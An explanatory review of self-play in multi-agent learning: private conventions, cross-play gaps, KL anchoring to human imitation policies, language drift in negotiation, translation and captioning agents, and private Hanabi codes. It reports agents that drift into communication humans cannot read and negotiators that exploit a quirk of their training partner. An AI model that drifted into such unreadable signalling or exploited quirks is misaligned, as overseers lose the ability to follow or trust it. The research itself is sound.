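# Language drift and alien conventions in self-play, and anchoring agents to human behavior

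## Why agents trained against themselves develop their own conventions

In self-play, an artificial agent trains with partners or opponents that are copies or earlier versions of itself. The agent begins by acting more or less at random. Over a very large number of games, it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Self-play has produced programs of superhuman strength at chess, Go and poker, but agents that learned only from each other often cannot work with anyone else. They settle on signals and habits that serve them well among themselves but that people cannot follow. Researchers have met this problem in programs that negotiate in English, in the card game Hanabi, in the board game Diplomacy and in simulated traffic. The most developed remedy keeps the agent close to a model of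 human behavior while it trains.

Self-play is appealing largely because it needs no data from people. MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that a simulator can supply unlimited training games. Current simulators produce between 300,000 and 20 million steps of experience per second on a single consumer graphics card, according to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The opponent also improves exactly as fast as the learner, so the learner always practices against an equal, but it never plays with anyone else.

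### Two opponents and the minimax guarantee

Developing its own conventions does not hurt an agent in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess and Go are examples if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. When self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

An equilibrium strategy is enough in a two-player zero-sum game because it guarantees a minimum average score against every possible opponent, including those the agent never met in training. Suppose A and B are the two players' equilibrium strategies, and the first player averages v when A meets B. B is a best response to A, so the second player can't do better against A by switching strategies. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, A averages at least v against any opponent. This minimax guarantee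 goes back to John von Neumann's 1928 theorem.

In a balanced game v is zero, which means that an agent playing its equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever sits opposite. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example. A player who picks each of the three with probability one third breaks even against a world champion, and also against a child who always plays rock. (The second half of that sentence is a limit on the guarantee: it protects the player from losing and does not promise the biggest possible win.)

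In chess and Go, then, a program can play moves that look strange to people without putting itself at risk, because an opening that survives the best possible reply will also survive a human one. Real programs only come near the equilibrium, so the guarantee is approximate for them, but it doesn't depend on the program having seen a human game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the general claim that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

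### What cooperation takes away

The argument above used the zero-sum property at the step where the second player's loss became the first player's gain, and that step fails in games that are not zero-sum. MacQueen and Wright give a simple example in which two players each choose a or b, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. "Both play a" and "both play b" are both equilibria. Suppose one agent learned a in self-play and another, in a separate training run, learned b. Each agent's strategy is perfect with its own training partner, but together they score 0, because a partner's departure from the equilibrium lowers both players' payoffs.

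A strategy's vulnerability is the score the agent gets with its training partners minus the score it gets with the worst new partners it might meet. In the matching game, the vulnerability is 1, which is the full payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is 0 at equilibrium.

More computing power does not help, because both runs in the matching game had already found an optimum. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that in any game involving cooperation, even self-play with infinite computing power and memory is not guaranteed to do well with people, since there may be any number of workable conventions and people use only a few of them. Language is their clearest example. Agents that learn from scratch in a cooperative game where they can exchange messages freely would almost certainly not arrive at English, and they would do badly with an English speaker.

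Driving simulations offer a finite version of the same test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving agents by self-play for 10¹¹ steps, under a simple reward and then under a more elaborate one. It tested them in traffic made up of copies of themselves and in traffic made up of cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance. More training steps did not close the gap in performance between the two kinds of traffic. An earlier self-play system, GigaFlow, avoided this problem by varying the reward during training, so that the agent met copies with many different driving styles. This is evidence that self-play can work in traffic when the training partners are varied, though GigaFlow's 1.6 billion simulated kilometers would probably not have been enough without that variety.

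Adding a third player can also break the guarantee, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. MacQueen and Wright construct a game in which players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can either relax or defend. If 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes, everyone scores zero and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. If just one of them attacks player 0 instead, it gains from player 0 but loses the same amount to its rival. If both switch at once, though, player 0 loses to both. Self-play has nevertheless beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright attribute this to the strategies it finds there, which lie in a part of the game that behaves almost like a collection of separate two-player contests, each with its own guarantee, but games built on coordination don't have this structure.

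### Conventions

The choice between a and b is, in miniature, what philosophers call a convention. The standard analysis is David Lewis's, from his book *Convention* (1969), which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in its entry *Convention* (2007), sets out clause by clause. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention if the following hold, and if everyone knows that they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on:

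1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that all but one at least already do;
5. there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, which everyone would want all to follow if all but one at least already followed it.

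An everyday example is the four-way stop, a crossing common in the United States where drivers from every direction must stop. The first to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together from neighboring roads, the one on the right goes first. Drivers care far more about avoiding a crash, or a long delay while they wave each other on, than about who crosses first, so each is content to follow the rule as long as the others do. Settling ties in favor of the driver on the left would be just as safe in a town where everyone did it, but a visitor used to the opposite rule would make that town's crossings less safe.

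"First come, first served" is less arbitrary than some conventions, because "last come, first served" would work badly anywhere. For this reason, some philosophers, including Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, hold that a rule can be more or less arbitrary, depending on how likely it was to emerge and persist. Self-play fits this view well, since separate training runs can be expected to agree on whatever the situation forces on them and to differ on the rest.

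Lewis's requirement of common knowledge is hard to apply to machines, because it is hard to say what a driving policy in a simulator knows about what other policies know. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that the requirement is too strict even for people. He described an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another as easily and for the same purpose. Researchers who train agents use "convention" in roughly Burge's sense. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game, and calls two conventions incompatible if mixing players from both produces a combination that is not an equilibrium.

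They also showed such conventions forming in a traffic game, where ten agents cross a small grid to reach their goals, each seeing only its own surroundings. The agents learned to keep left in some training runs and right in others. Agents scored well with the partners they had trained with and worse with partners from a run that had learned the opposite convention.

Signals also get their meanings by accident. The agents in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) learned to obey a traffic light at a simulated crossing, but they observed the light only as one of three states, with no color. To draw their plots, the researchers had to watch each trained policy and work out which state it treated as red, which as yellow and which as green.

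In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, got through the intersections in the researchers' constructed scenarios without collisions. In benchmark tests, however, they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The effects of convention are hard to separate in practice from those of a reward that left something out. Cornelisse and colleagues observe that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to do so in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Each of these may be safe when all the other drivers are copies of the agent.

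### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduced the problem to a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers without talking. If you choose the same lever, you both get its reward; otherwise, neither of you gets anything. Nine of the levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. The levers are unmarked and their order means nothing, so you can only tell them apart by their rewards.

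In self-play, one policy controls both players, and it gets the highest score, 1.0, when both choose the same 1.0 lever. Any of the nine 1.0 levers works equally well. Successful self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because a player whose partner is certain to make the same choice has no reason to accept less.

Each training run settles on one of nine identical levers, all equally likely. When agents from two separate runs are paired, the chance that both settled on the same lever is 1/9, so their expected score is 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds, and the self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

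What should strangers do? Say that each picks the 0.9 lever with probability p. Without labels they have no way to favor one of the other nine, so the remaining probability spreads evenly over them. The expected score is then

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

At p = 0 this gives the self-play agents' score of 0.11, and at p = 1 it gives 0.9. Every value of p in between gives less than 0.9; p = ½, for instance, gives about 0.25. The 0.9 lever is the only one strangers can agree on, and choosing it scores about eight times as much as choosing among the levers worth 1.0. If all ten levers were worth 1.0, strangers could average at most 0.1. Reducing one lever's value to 0.9 lets them do far better because it makes that lever different from the rest.

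This argument depends heavily on the levers having no labels. If they were numbered, many people would probably choose the first and expect others to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling made such focal points famous by asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place. Focal points come from a shared background, and an agent trained from scratch has none. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded them because they wanted a method that finds the 0.9 lever from the structure of the game alone, and their training method, Other-Play, does so. The alternative is to give agents the missing background in the form of data about what people do.

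### Measuring the gap between partners

The contrast between 1.0 and 0.11 generalizes to a test that needs no human subjects. A self-play score is what an agent earns with the partner it trained with, while a cross-play score is what agents from separate training runs earn together. A large gap between the two indicates a private convention. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working with a new partner without time to adapt.

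Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. Out of a possible 25 points, the agents averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other.

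A low cross-play score is strong evidence that an agent will cooperate poorly with people, since it cannot cooperate even with agents trained by the same method. A high score is much weaker evidence that it will cooperate well. One self-play agent in the same work scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, but averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. Its training method evidently produced much the same conventions in each run, but the club members used different ones.

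### Imitation policies and KL divergence

Training an agent to share human conventions requires some representation of what people do, usually an imitation policy trained by behavioral cloning. Researchers take records of human play or driving, which pair each situation with the action a person took, and train a model to give those actions as high a probability as possible. The model predicts people fairly well but tends to play worse than they do. Bakhtin and colleagues note that such models fall short of the players they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy. So researchers rarely want the imitation policy as the finished agent. They use it as an anchor policy, which stays fixed while the agent learns by self-play and is penalized for departing from it. A larger penalty weight, written λ (lambda), keeps the agent closer to the anchor.

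The penalty needs a measure of distance between two policies, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the actions x. In words: go through the actions as often as P takes them, and average the logarithm of how much more likely P makes each one than Q does. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters.

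Go back to the tie at the four-way stop, and suppose that an imitation policy trained on human drivers gives 0.9 to "the right-hand car goes first" and 0.1 to "the left-hand car goes first". The agent treats the two as equally good, (0.5, 0.5). With the agent first, the divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51.

With the anchor first, it is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37.

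The first order, agent‖anchor, penalizes the agent for doing what people seldom do. In this example, most of the penalty comes from the agent letting the left-hand car go half the time. This order penalizes the agent less for never doing something that people sometimes do. The second order, anchor‖agent, penalizes the agent for giving little probability to things people do, and penalizes it less for adding habits of its own.

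If people let the right-hand car go first nine times in ten, an agent that always does so gets a penalty of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, under D(agent‖anchor). Under D(anchor‖agent) the penalty is infinite, because the agent never does what people do one time in ten. (In practice it is large but finite, because a neural network's probabilities do not quite reach zero.) One would therefore expect the first order to let an agent settle on a single human convention, and the second to keep more of the variety in human behavior. Bakhtin and colleagues subtract λ·D(agent‖anchor) from the agent's payoff in Diplomacy, while Cornelisse and colleagues add λ·D(anchor‖agent) to the training loss of their driving agents.

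The lever game shows how little weight such a penalty may need. Suppose people choose lever 1, which pays 1.0, 60 percent of the time and spread the rest of their choices evenly over the other nine. With the agent‖anchor penalty and λ = 0.1, two agents that settle on lever 1 score about 0.95 each after the penalty, and two that settle on another of the 1.0 levers score about 0.69 each. The nine 1.0 levers pay the same, so a small penalty is enough to favor lever 1, and it lowers each agent's score there by only about 0.05. The penalty has to act early, however. If both agents have already settled on lever 7, an agent that moves alone to lever 1 gives up a full point of reward to save 0.26 in penalty, so neither moves.

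## 2017 to 2021: dialogue agents that drift away from English

An agent can talk with people only if it shares thousands of their conventions, from word meanings to what a speaker may leave unsaid. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups studied what happens to language when agents use it to earn a reward together. Some agents started with no language and invented codes that outsiders could not read. Others first learned English from human examples and then moved away from it during self-play, which researchers call language drift. The models were small, mostly recurrent neural networks (an older design that reads text one word at a time) with a few hundred units per layer, and some wrote poor English before self-play began. The numerical results do not carry over to the large language models whose reasoning text became hard to read in 2025 and 2026, but the mechanisms are easier to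 see in the small models.

### Codes invented from scratch

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, gave a population of simulated agents goals to achieve and a channel for sending symbols that had no meaning at the start. The agents developed a definite vocabulary and syntax for the symbols. Without the channel, they pointed and guided each other instead.

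Reward alone can therefore produce a code with the structure of a language, but it often doesn't. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had two agents play a game in which one sees an object and the other must find out two of its properties by exchanging symbols. A compositional code, with separate symbols for "blue" and "triangle", would let the pair describe a blue triangle even if none had appeared in training. Such a code earned the maximum reward on the training objects, but so did others, and the agents tended to learn those. With 64 symbols each, they got both properties right for every training object but for only 25.6 percent of new ones. In a setting that left the answering agent four symbols, the code did become compositional, and the share of new objects with both properties right rose to 74.4 percent.

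Sometimes agents develop no code at all. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, describe the "babbling equilibrium", where the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither agent can do better by changing its behavior alone, so agents that start with random behavior can get stuck there. Starting from human language avoids this, because the agents already have a way of communicating that works.

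### The negotiation agents of 2017

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk to bargain in pairs over a few books, hats and balls, and collected 5,808 dialogues. Each worker had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole pool, and both workers scored zero if they failed to agree. A policy trained to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it was too willing to compromise.

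To make the agent bargain better, Lewis and colleagues let it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it with the value of the deal it got. They found that updating both copies "led to divergence from human language", so they kept the partner fixed as the original imitation policy and gave the learner one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. Because the partner never changed, the learner had to keep writing messages that a model of English speakers could respond to.

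The June 2017 paper mentions the divergence in one sentence, as the reason for holding the partner fixed, and describes no emergency. Press reports later that summer were more dramatic, saying that Facebook had shut its bots down after they invented their own language. In fact, the researchers had dropped a training setup that did not suit their purpose. The improved agents went on to negotiate with people on Mechanical Turk, few of whom seemed to realize that they were talking to a machine.

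Fixing the partner had its own drawback, because the learner became good at beating that particular partner. Against the imitation policy, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3 to their 5.0, slightly below the imitation policy's 4.7. People were more likely to walk away from it, and 67.3 percent of its negotiations with them ended in a deal, compared with 76.5 percent for the imitation policy. Lewis and colleagues also added a planning step, in which the agent simulated five endings for each of ten candidate messages. This raised its average in completed deals with people to 8.0, but only 57.2 percent of negotiations ended in a deal.

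The goal-driven agents tended to repeat the same demand, which works better on the imitation policy than on a person. They also learned to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest the agents learned this because these phrases usually came near the end of the human dialogues, so a partner trained on those dialogues rarely kept bargaining after them. The agents still wrote English, but they used these phrases in a way that depended on a quirk of their training partner.

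### The translation game

A negotiator's drift from English is hard to measure, because there is no single correct thing to say in a negotiation. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game instead. Agent A translates a French sentence into English, and agent B translates A's English into German. The sentences are photo captions that exist in all three languages, so the researchers could compare both A's English and B's German with human versions.

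Both agents first learned from ordinary translated text, so the game begins in English. Then, for each caption, A writes an English message, B reads it, and A gets a reward equal to the log probability that B gives to the correct German caption. B learns from the correct German in the usual supervised way. A gets no reward for writing good English. Lee and colleagues also limited each message to the length of the French sentence, because A would otherwise keep repeating the same word.

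They compared this plain reward with two additions:

- a language-model score: β·log p(message), where p is the probability that a separate model of English text gives to the message, and β is a weight;
- a picture score, from a model trained to match captions with photographs, which is high when the message fits the photograph that the caption describes.

The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

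| Training after the agents had learned to translate | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| B only, with A frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Plain reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Plain reward + pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Plain reward + language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same + pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Plain reward + language model of photo captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
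| The same + pictures | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the plain reward, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost 15. About 6 of those 8 points would have come from training B alone, so A's drift added roughly 2. One caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated to the end of the message. B still produced a German sentence about an older man in black. In one training run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages whose human version contained "child", although nothing in the training data connects the two words.

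The language-model score restored much of the English, but it helped the form of the language more than its meaning. Lee and colleagues counted how often A produced a word of a given type when the human translation contained it. With the language-model score, A produced 72 percent of the articles and other determiners, up from 57 percent with the plain reward, and 84 percent of the full stops, up from 36. Nouns rose only from 38 to 39 percent and verbs from 17 to 18, while adjectives fell from 32 to 21. Adding pictures raised nouns to 43 percent, verbs to 26 and adjectives to 33.

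This happens because the language model scores the English sentence without seeing the French. "A man in a jacket" is as good English as "a man in a black jacket", whichever one is the correct translation. (The same limit bears on whether penalizing departures from human text could keep a language model's reasoning readable.) Messages from agents trained with the language-model score alone were slightly more probable English than those from agents also trained with pictures, but they were further from the human translations.

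The case for pictures in particular is weaker. They added 1 to 2 points of English BLEU, about as much as scores varied between training runs, although they did better in every comparison under a paired test on individual sentences. The choice of English text mattered at least as much. A language model of photo captions without pictures worked better (25.05) than a language model of Wikipedia text with them (23.65). Using pictures also requires a dataset that has one for every sentence.

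### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

A message can be grammatical and true and still mislead a human reader. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studies this with a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes. Only the speaker is told which scene is the target, and it must describe that scene so that the listener picks it. The speaker starts as a captioning model trained on human descriptions. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of drift in this game.

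Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. After training on reward alone, a speaker described a scene with a tent as "it is camping camping", and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measure it by the probability that a general language model assigns to the message.

In semantic drift, a sentence is well formed but doesn't fit what it describes. One speaker came to use "tree" for the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree". Semantic drift is measured by the probability of the message under a model that also sees the picture.

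Pragmatic drift changes how a listener interprets a message, even when the message is fluent and true. In one test, the speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener that had trained with the speaker picked the right one. The two agents had evidently given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate pragmatic drift by comparing the speaker's success with its training partner to its success with people, because no automatic score of the text can detect it.

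They isolated pragmatic drift with a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target scene, which ruled out bad grammar and false descriptions. When self-play trained only the part of the speaker that chooses a caption, its training partner picked the right scene 88 percent of the time and people 92 percent. When self-play also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's success rose to 96 percent while people's fell to 88. The Hanabi agents in the previous section showed the same pattern, but here it appeared even though people had written every caption.

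### Reranking the sentences of a pretrained model

Lazaridou and colleagues' own remedy is to train a captioning model on human descriptions and then freeze it. For each game, the captioner proposes 20 sentences about the target scene, and a small separate model trained on the reward picks one to send. Self-play can therefore change which sentence the speaker sends but not how the captioner writes. In the version that did best with people, the small model estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading each sentence, and combines that estimate with the captioner's probability for the sentence.

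The researchers collected 400 judgments from people for each speaker. The table shows how often the listener chose correctly when the two scenes were similar; guessing gives 0.50.

| Speaker | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Code learned from scratch | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captioning model without reward training | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captioning model retrained on reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
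| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reward and supervision mixed | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Reranking (best version) | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The agents with the invented code did best with each other, but people who read their messages did no better than chance. Retraining the captioner on reward made it worse for people, and a penalty on KL divergence from the pretrained model recovered only part of the loss. Reranking was the only approach that improved on the untouched captioner, and it came close to the 0.87 that people achieved when the speaker picked the most distinctive human caption.

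Reranking depends on the frozen model proposing at least one suitable sentence. The captioner could do this easily because it had learned from descriptions of the same kind of cartoon scene. Lazaridou and colleagues expected reranking to do poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not fit the situation at all.

A fixed listener also helped. Lazaridou and colleagues trained it in advance to respond to distinctive human captions, then used it to reward the speakers. With this listener, the captioner retrained under a KL penalty scored 0.75 with people, up from 0.69, and the best reranker scored 0.87, about the same as before.

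### Mixing supervision with self-play

Lewis and colleagues ran one supervised update after every four reward updates, a method that Lowe and colleagues later named supervised self-play. The idea is that the target language must both agree with the human examples and earn a high reward.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents should learn from human examples before self-play. In the smallest version of their game, a speaker uses one of ten words to describe an object of one of ten types. Agents that began with self-play reliably invented a working code. Supervised training on some of the words then corrected those words but left the others unchanged, so two words could end up meaning the same type and the code stopped working. Agents that learned the human examples first used self-play to find sensible meanings for the words the examples didn't cover. This was evidence against the hope, common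 in research on invented languages, that agents could develop a language on their own and translate it into a human one afterwards.

In a harder game, where the listener has to pick one photograph out of ten from an English description, alternating between supervision and self-play worked much better than a single phase of supervision followed by self-play. Performance on human descriptions usually fell after each block of self-play and recovered after the next block of supervision, with a net gain over time. Keeping the speaker frozen for part of training helped slightly, and the alternating schedules differed little from one another. A larger improvement came from training 50 pairs of agents from different random starts and then teaching a single new agent to imitate them all. The agents were tested on human-written descriptions, not in conversation with live people.

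### What the remedies have to do with KL divergence

Mixing in supervision and adding a language-model score look like unrelated tricks, but both are close relatives of a KL penalty. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, set out the connection. Call the agent's distribution over messages P and the human one Q. With the anchor first,

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln Q] − E_Q[ln P],

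where E_Q is the average over messages drawn from Q. The agent cannot affect the first term, so lowering this divergence means raising the probability it gives to what people wrote. Supervised updates on human data do exactly that.

With the agent first,

D(P‖Q) = E_P[ln P] − E_P[ln Q].

Lowering this means writing messages that are probable under Q, which the language-model score rewards, while keeping P spread over many messages. The entropy of P measures this spread.

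Lu and colleagues tried the agent-first penalty in the translation game, with a model of English photo captions as Q. It did worse than the plain reward in both English and German. They blamed the penalty's entropy term, because removing it gave better results than the plain reward in both languages, though the agents still drifted. The experiment is a weak test of anchoring in general because Q had no access to the French sentence. It could only push the agent toward typical English captions, not toward the way a person would translate that sentence.

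### Seeded iterated learning

The remedy that Lu and colleagues proposed goes back to research on how human languages evolve. When learners pick up a language from a limited number of examples, they tend to acquire its regular patterns and miss its oddities, so passing a language from one generation to the next makes it more regular. Seeded iterated learning applies this to an agent that already knows some English, called the student:

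1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task by self-play for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for a set of training examples.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages, then return to step 1.

The student never learns directly from the reward, and training uses no human text after the initial stage. In the translation game, the teacher trained for 4,000 steps of self-play and the student for only 200 steps of imitation. The agent that reads the messages then trained for 300 steps to adapt to the new student.

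Lu and colleagues trained their agents somewhat differently from Lee and colleagues, so their scores are best compared with one another rather than with those of Lee and colleagues. The agents began at 29.4 BLEU in English and 15.7 in German. Plain self-play raised the German score to 27.1 but lowered the English score to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score to 28.3 and kept the English score at 29.4.

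With its supervised part and the reward weighted equally, supervised self-play scored 27.4 in German and 29.7 in English, so the advantage of the new method was small. Its messages were also more probable English than the original model's, but a model that matched messages to photographs did no better with them. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of translations. When they could see the French sentence, the judges preferred seeded iterated learning to supervised self-play 63 percent of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. They clearly preferred human translations to those of every method.

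The evidence for the mechanism is better. In most rounds the student's English was more probable than its teacher's, as one would expect if brief imitation filters out the oddities. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary self-play, the English began to deteriorate sharply, so only the repeated imitation had been holding back the drift.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues followed up in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) by training both methods for longer. Agents trained with supervised self-play suddenly lost their English after about 150,000 steps in every run. Giving the human examples more weight only delayed the collapse. When it happened, the updates from the reward and from the human examples began to push the speaker's parameters in opposing directions. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it gave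 a lower probability to sentences that people had written.

Lu and colleagues' combined method adds the human examples to the teacher's training and trains the student only by imitation. It avoided the collapse and kept the highest English BLEU of the methods they compared, with about the same German BLEU. It also predicted human sentences better than seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as supervised self-play. Lu and colleagues say they do not know exactly how conflicting updates would trigger drift.

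### One listener for several tasks

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, changed the tasks instead of adding human data during self-play. They studied pairs in which an instructor writes a command and an executor carries it out. In their simplest example, the instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

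Let θ_E be the probability that the executor follows a command's literal meaning, and θ_I the probability that the instructor sends the right command. Training raises θ_I when θ_E is above one half and lowers it when θ_E is below, and θ_I affects θ_E in the same way. Suppose the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor at 0.2. The instructor is further from one half, so θ_E falls below one half before θ_I can rise above it, and the pair ends up using "push red" to mean blue while still earning the full reward. Jacob and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever θ_E + θ_I starts below 1.

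A second instructor starts with the same habits, but in its task the buttons are swapped, with blue for the triangle and red for the square. Both instructors send their commands to the same executor. At the start, the two tasks push the executor equally in opposite directions, so the instructors' shared bad habits cancel out. Meanwhile, each instructor learns how the executor already understands the words. As long as the executor starts above one half, it keeps the English meanings. The proof covers only this tiny game, in which a single number describes each agent.

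Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. The instructor could send only the 500 most common commands from a set of human games, so the commands stayed grammatical and only their meanings could drift. One executor trained only on the original game, while another trained on three versions with different rules about which units beat which, with a separate instructor for each version.

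After training on the original game alone, the executor often built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. This mistake helped it because spearmen are slightly stronger in that game. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed over the unit types in the commands, was 2.98 for the executor trained on one game and 1.98 for the one trained on three.

Both executors then played the original game with an instructor that had learned only from human commands. The executor trained on one version of the game won 48.4 percent of its matches, and the one trained on three won 60.7 percent. Part of this difference reflects better play in general, because the executor trained on three versions also won more often with its own instructor, 76.5 percent against 65.7. Changing instructors lowered the win rates by similar amounts, 17 points for the executor trained on one version and 16 for the other.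 The count of wrongly built units is therefore better evidence that training on several tasks preserved the meanings of words. Neither test used a human instructor.

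## 2019 to 2021: Hanabi agents that fail with new partners

Unlike the instructors in MiniRTS, Hanabi players have hardly any human vocabulary to drift away from. The rules let them point out only the colors and numbers of each other's cards, so a good team needs conventions to pack more meaning into those few signals. This makes the game a severe test for agents trained by self-play. Between 2019 and 2021, research on Hanabi produced some of the clearest cases of agents that could not play with new partners, and several attempts to prevent this without human data.

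### The rules

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Two to five players work together to build one stack per color, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card they place, so the maximum is 25. Players hold their cards facing outward and see everyone's hand but their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one color, or of one number, in another player's hand;
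- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card is not the next one in its color.

A team that loses its third life scores zero under the published rules, although some researchers count the cards it had placed by then.

In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify both the color and the number of all 25 cards it needs to play, so players also have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint. If a partner points out a single red card in your hand early in the game, it is probably a red 1 that you should play, because they would have little reason to mention it otherwise. Even beginners reason this way in their first game.

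Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the next white card to play is the 2 and nobody has played a red card. Ann tells Carl that he holds a 2. It is the red 2, but Carl will assume it is the white one and try to play it. Ben, who plays between them, sees the red 2 and knows this would be a mistake. The only sensible explanation for Ann's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and should play it now. He plays it, which makes Carl's red 2 playable, so one hint leads to two successful plays.

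### Private codes

The finesse is hard, but a person can work it out from the situation. Self-play also produces conventions that nobody could work out. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, give the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left, whether or not that card is blue. Agents that trained together can give this exact instruction using one hint token, but any other partner would think the hint was about the blue cards.

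Hu and colleagues found that the agents they trained with the Simplified Action Decoder used hints as codes. One agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Misunderstandings like this explain why these agents did so badly with partners from other runs.

A private code can convey a lot with one hint. In a five-player game, HatBot, a program with hand-written rules, uses a single hint to tell each of the other four players what to do. A fixed rule recommends that each of them play or discard one of their four cards, so there are eight possible recommendations per player. HatBot numbers these, adds up the four players' numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by eight. It signals the remainder by choosing among eight kinds of hint, a color hint or a number hint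 to any one of the four players. Each partner can see the other three hands, so it works out their recommendations and subtracts their numbers to find its own. The color or number named in the hint is irrelevant. WTFWThat, a program with a related code, averages 24.89 points with five players and reaches the full 25 in 91.5 percent of games. People could learn HatBot's code, as Bard and colleagues note, but they would have to be told about it first.

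### The Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues proposed two tests for learning agents. In the first, an agent plays with copies of itself. In the second, it joins teammates it has never played with, after seeing ten sample games that those teammates played among themselves.

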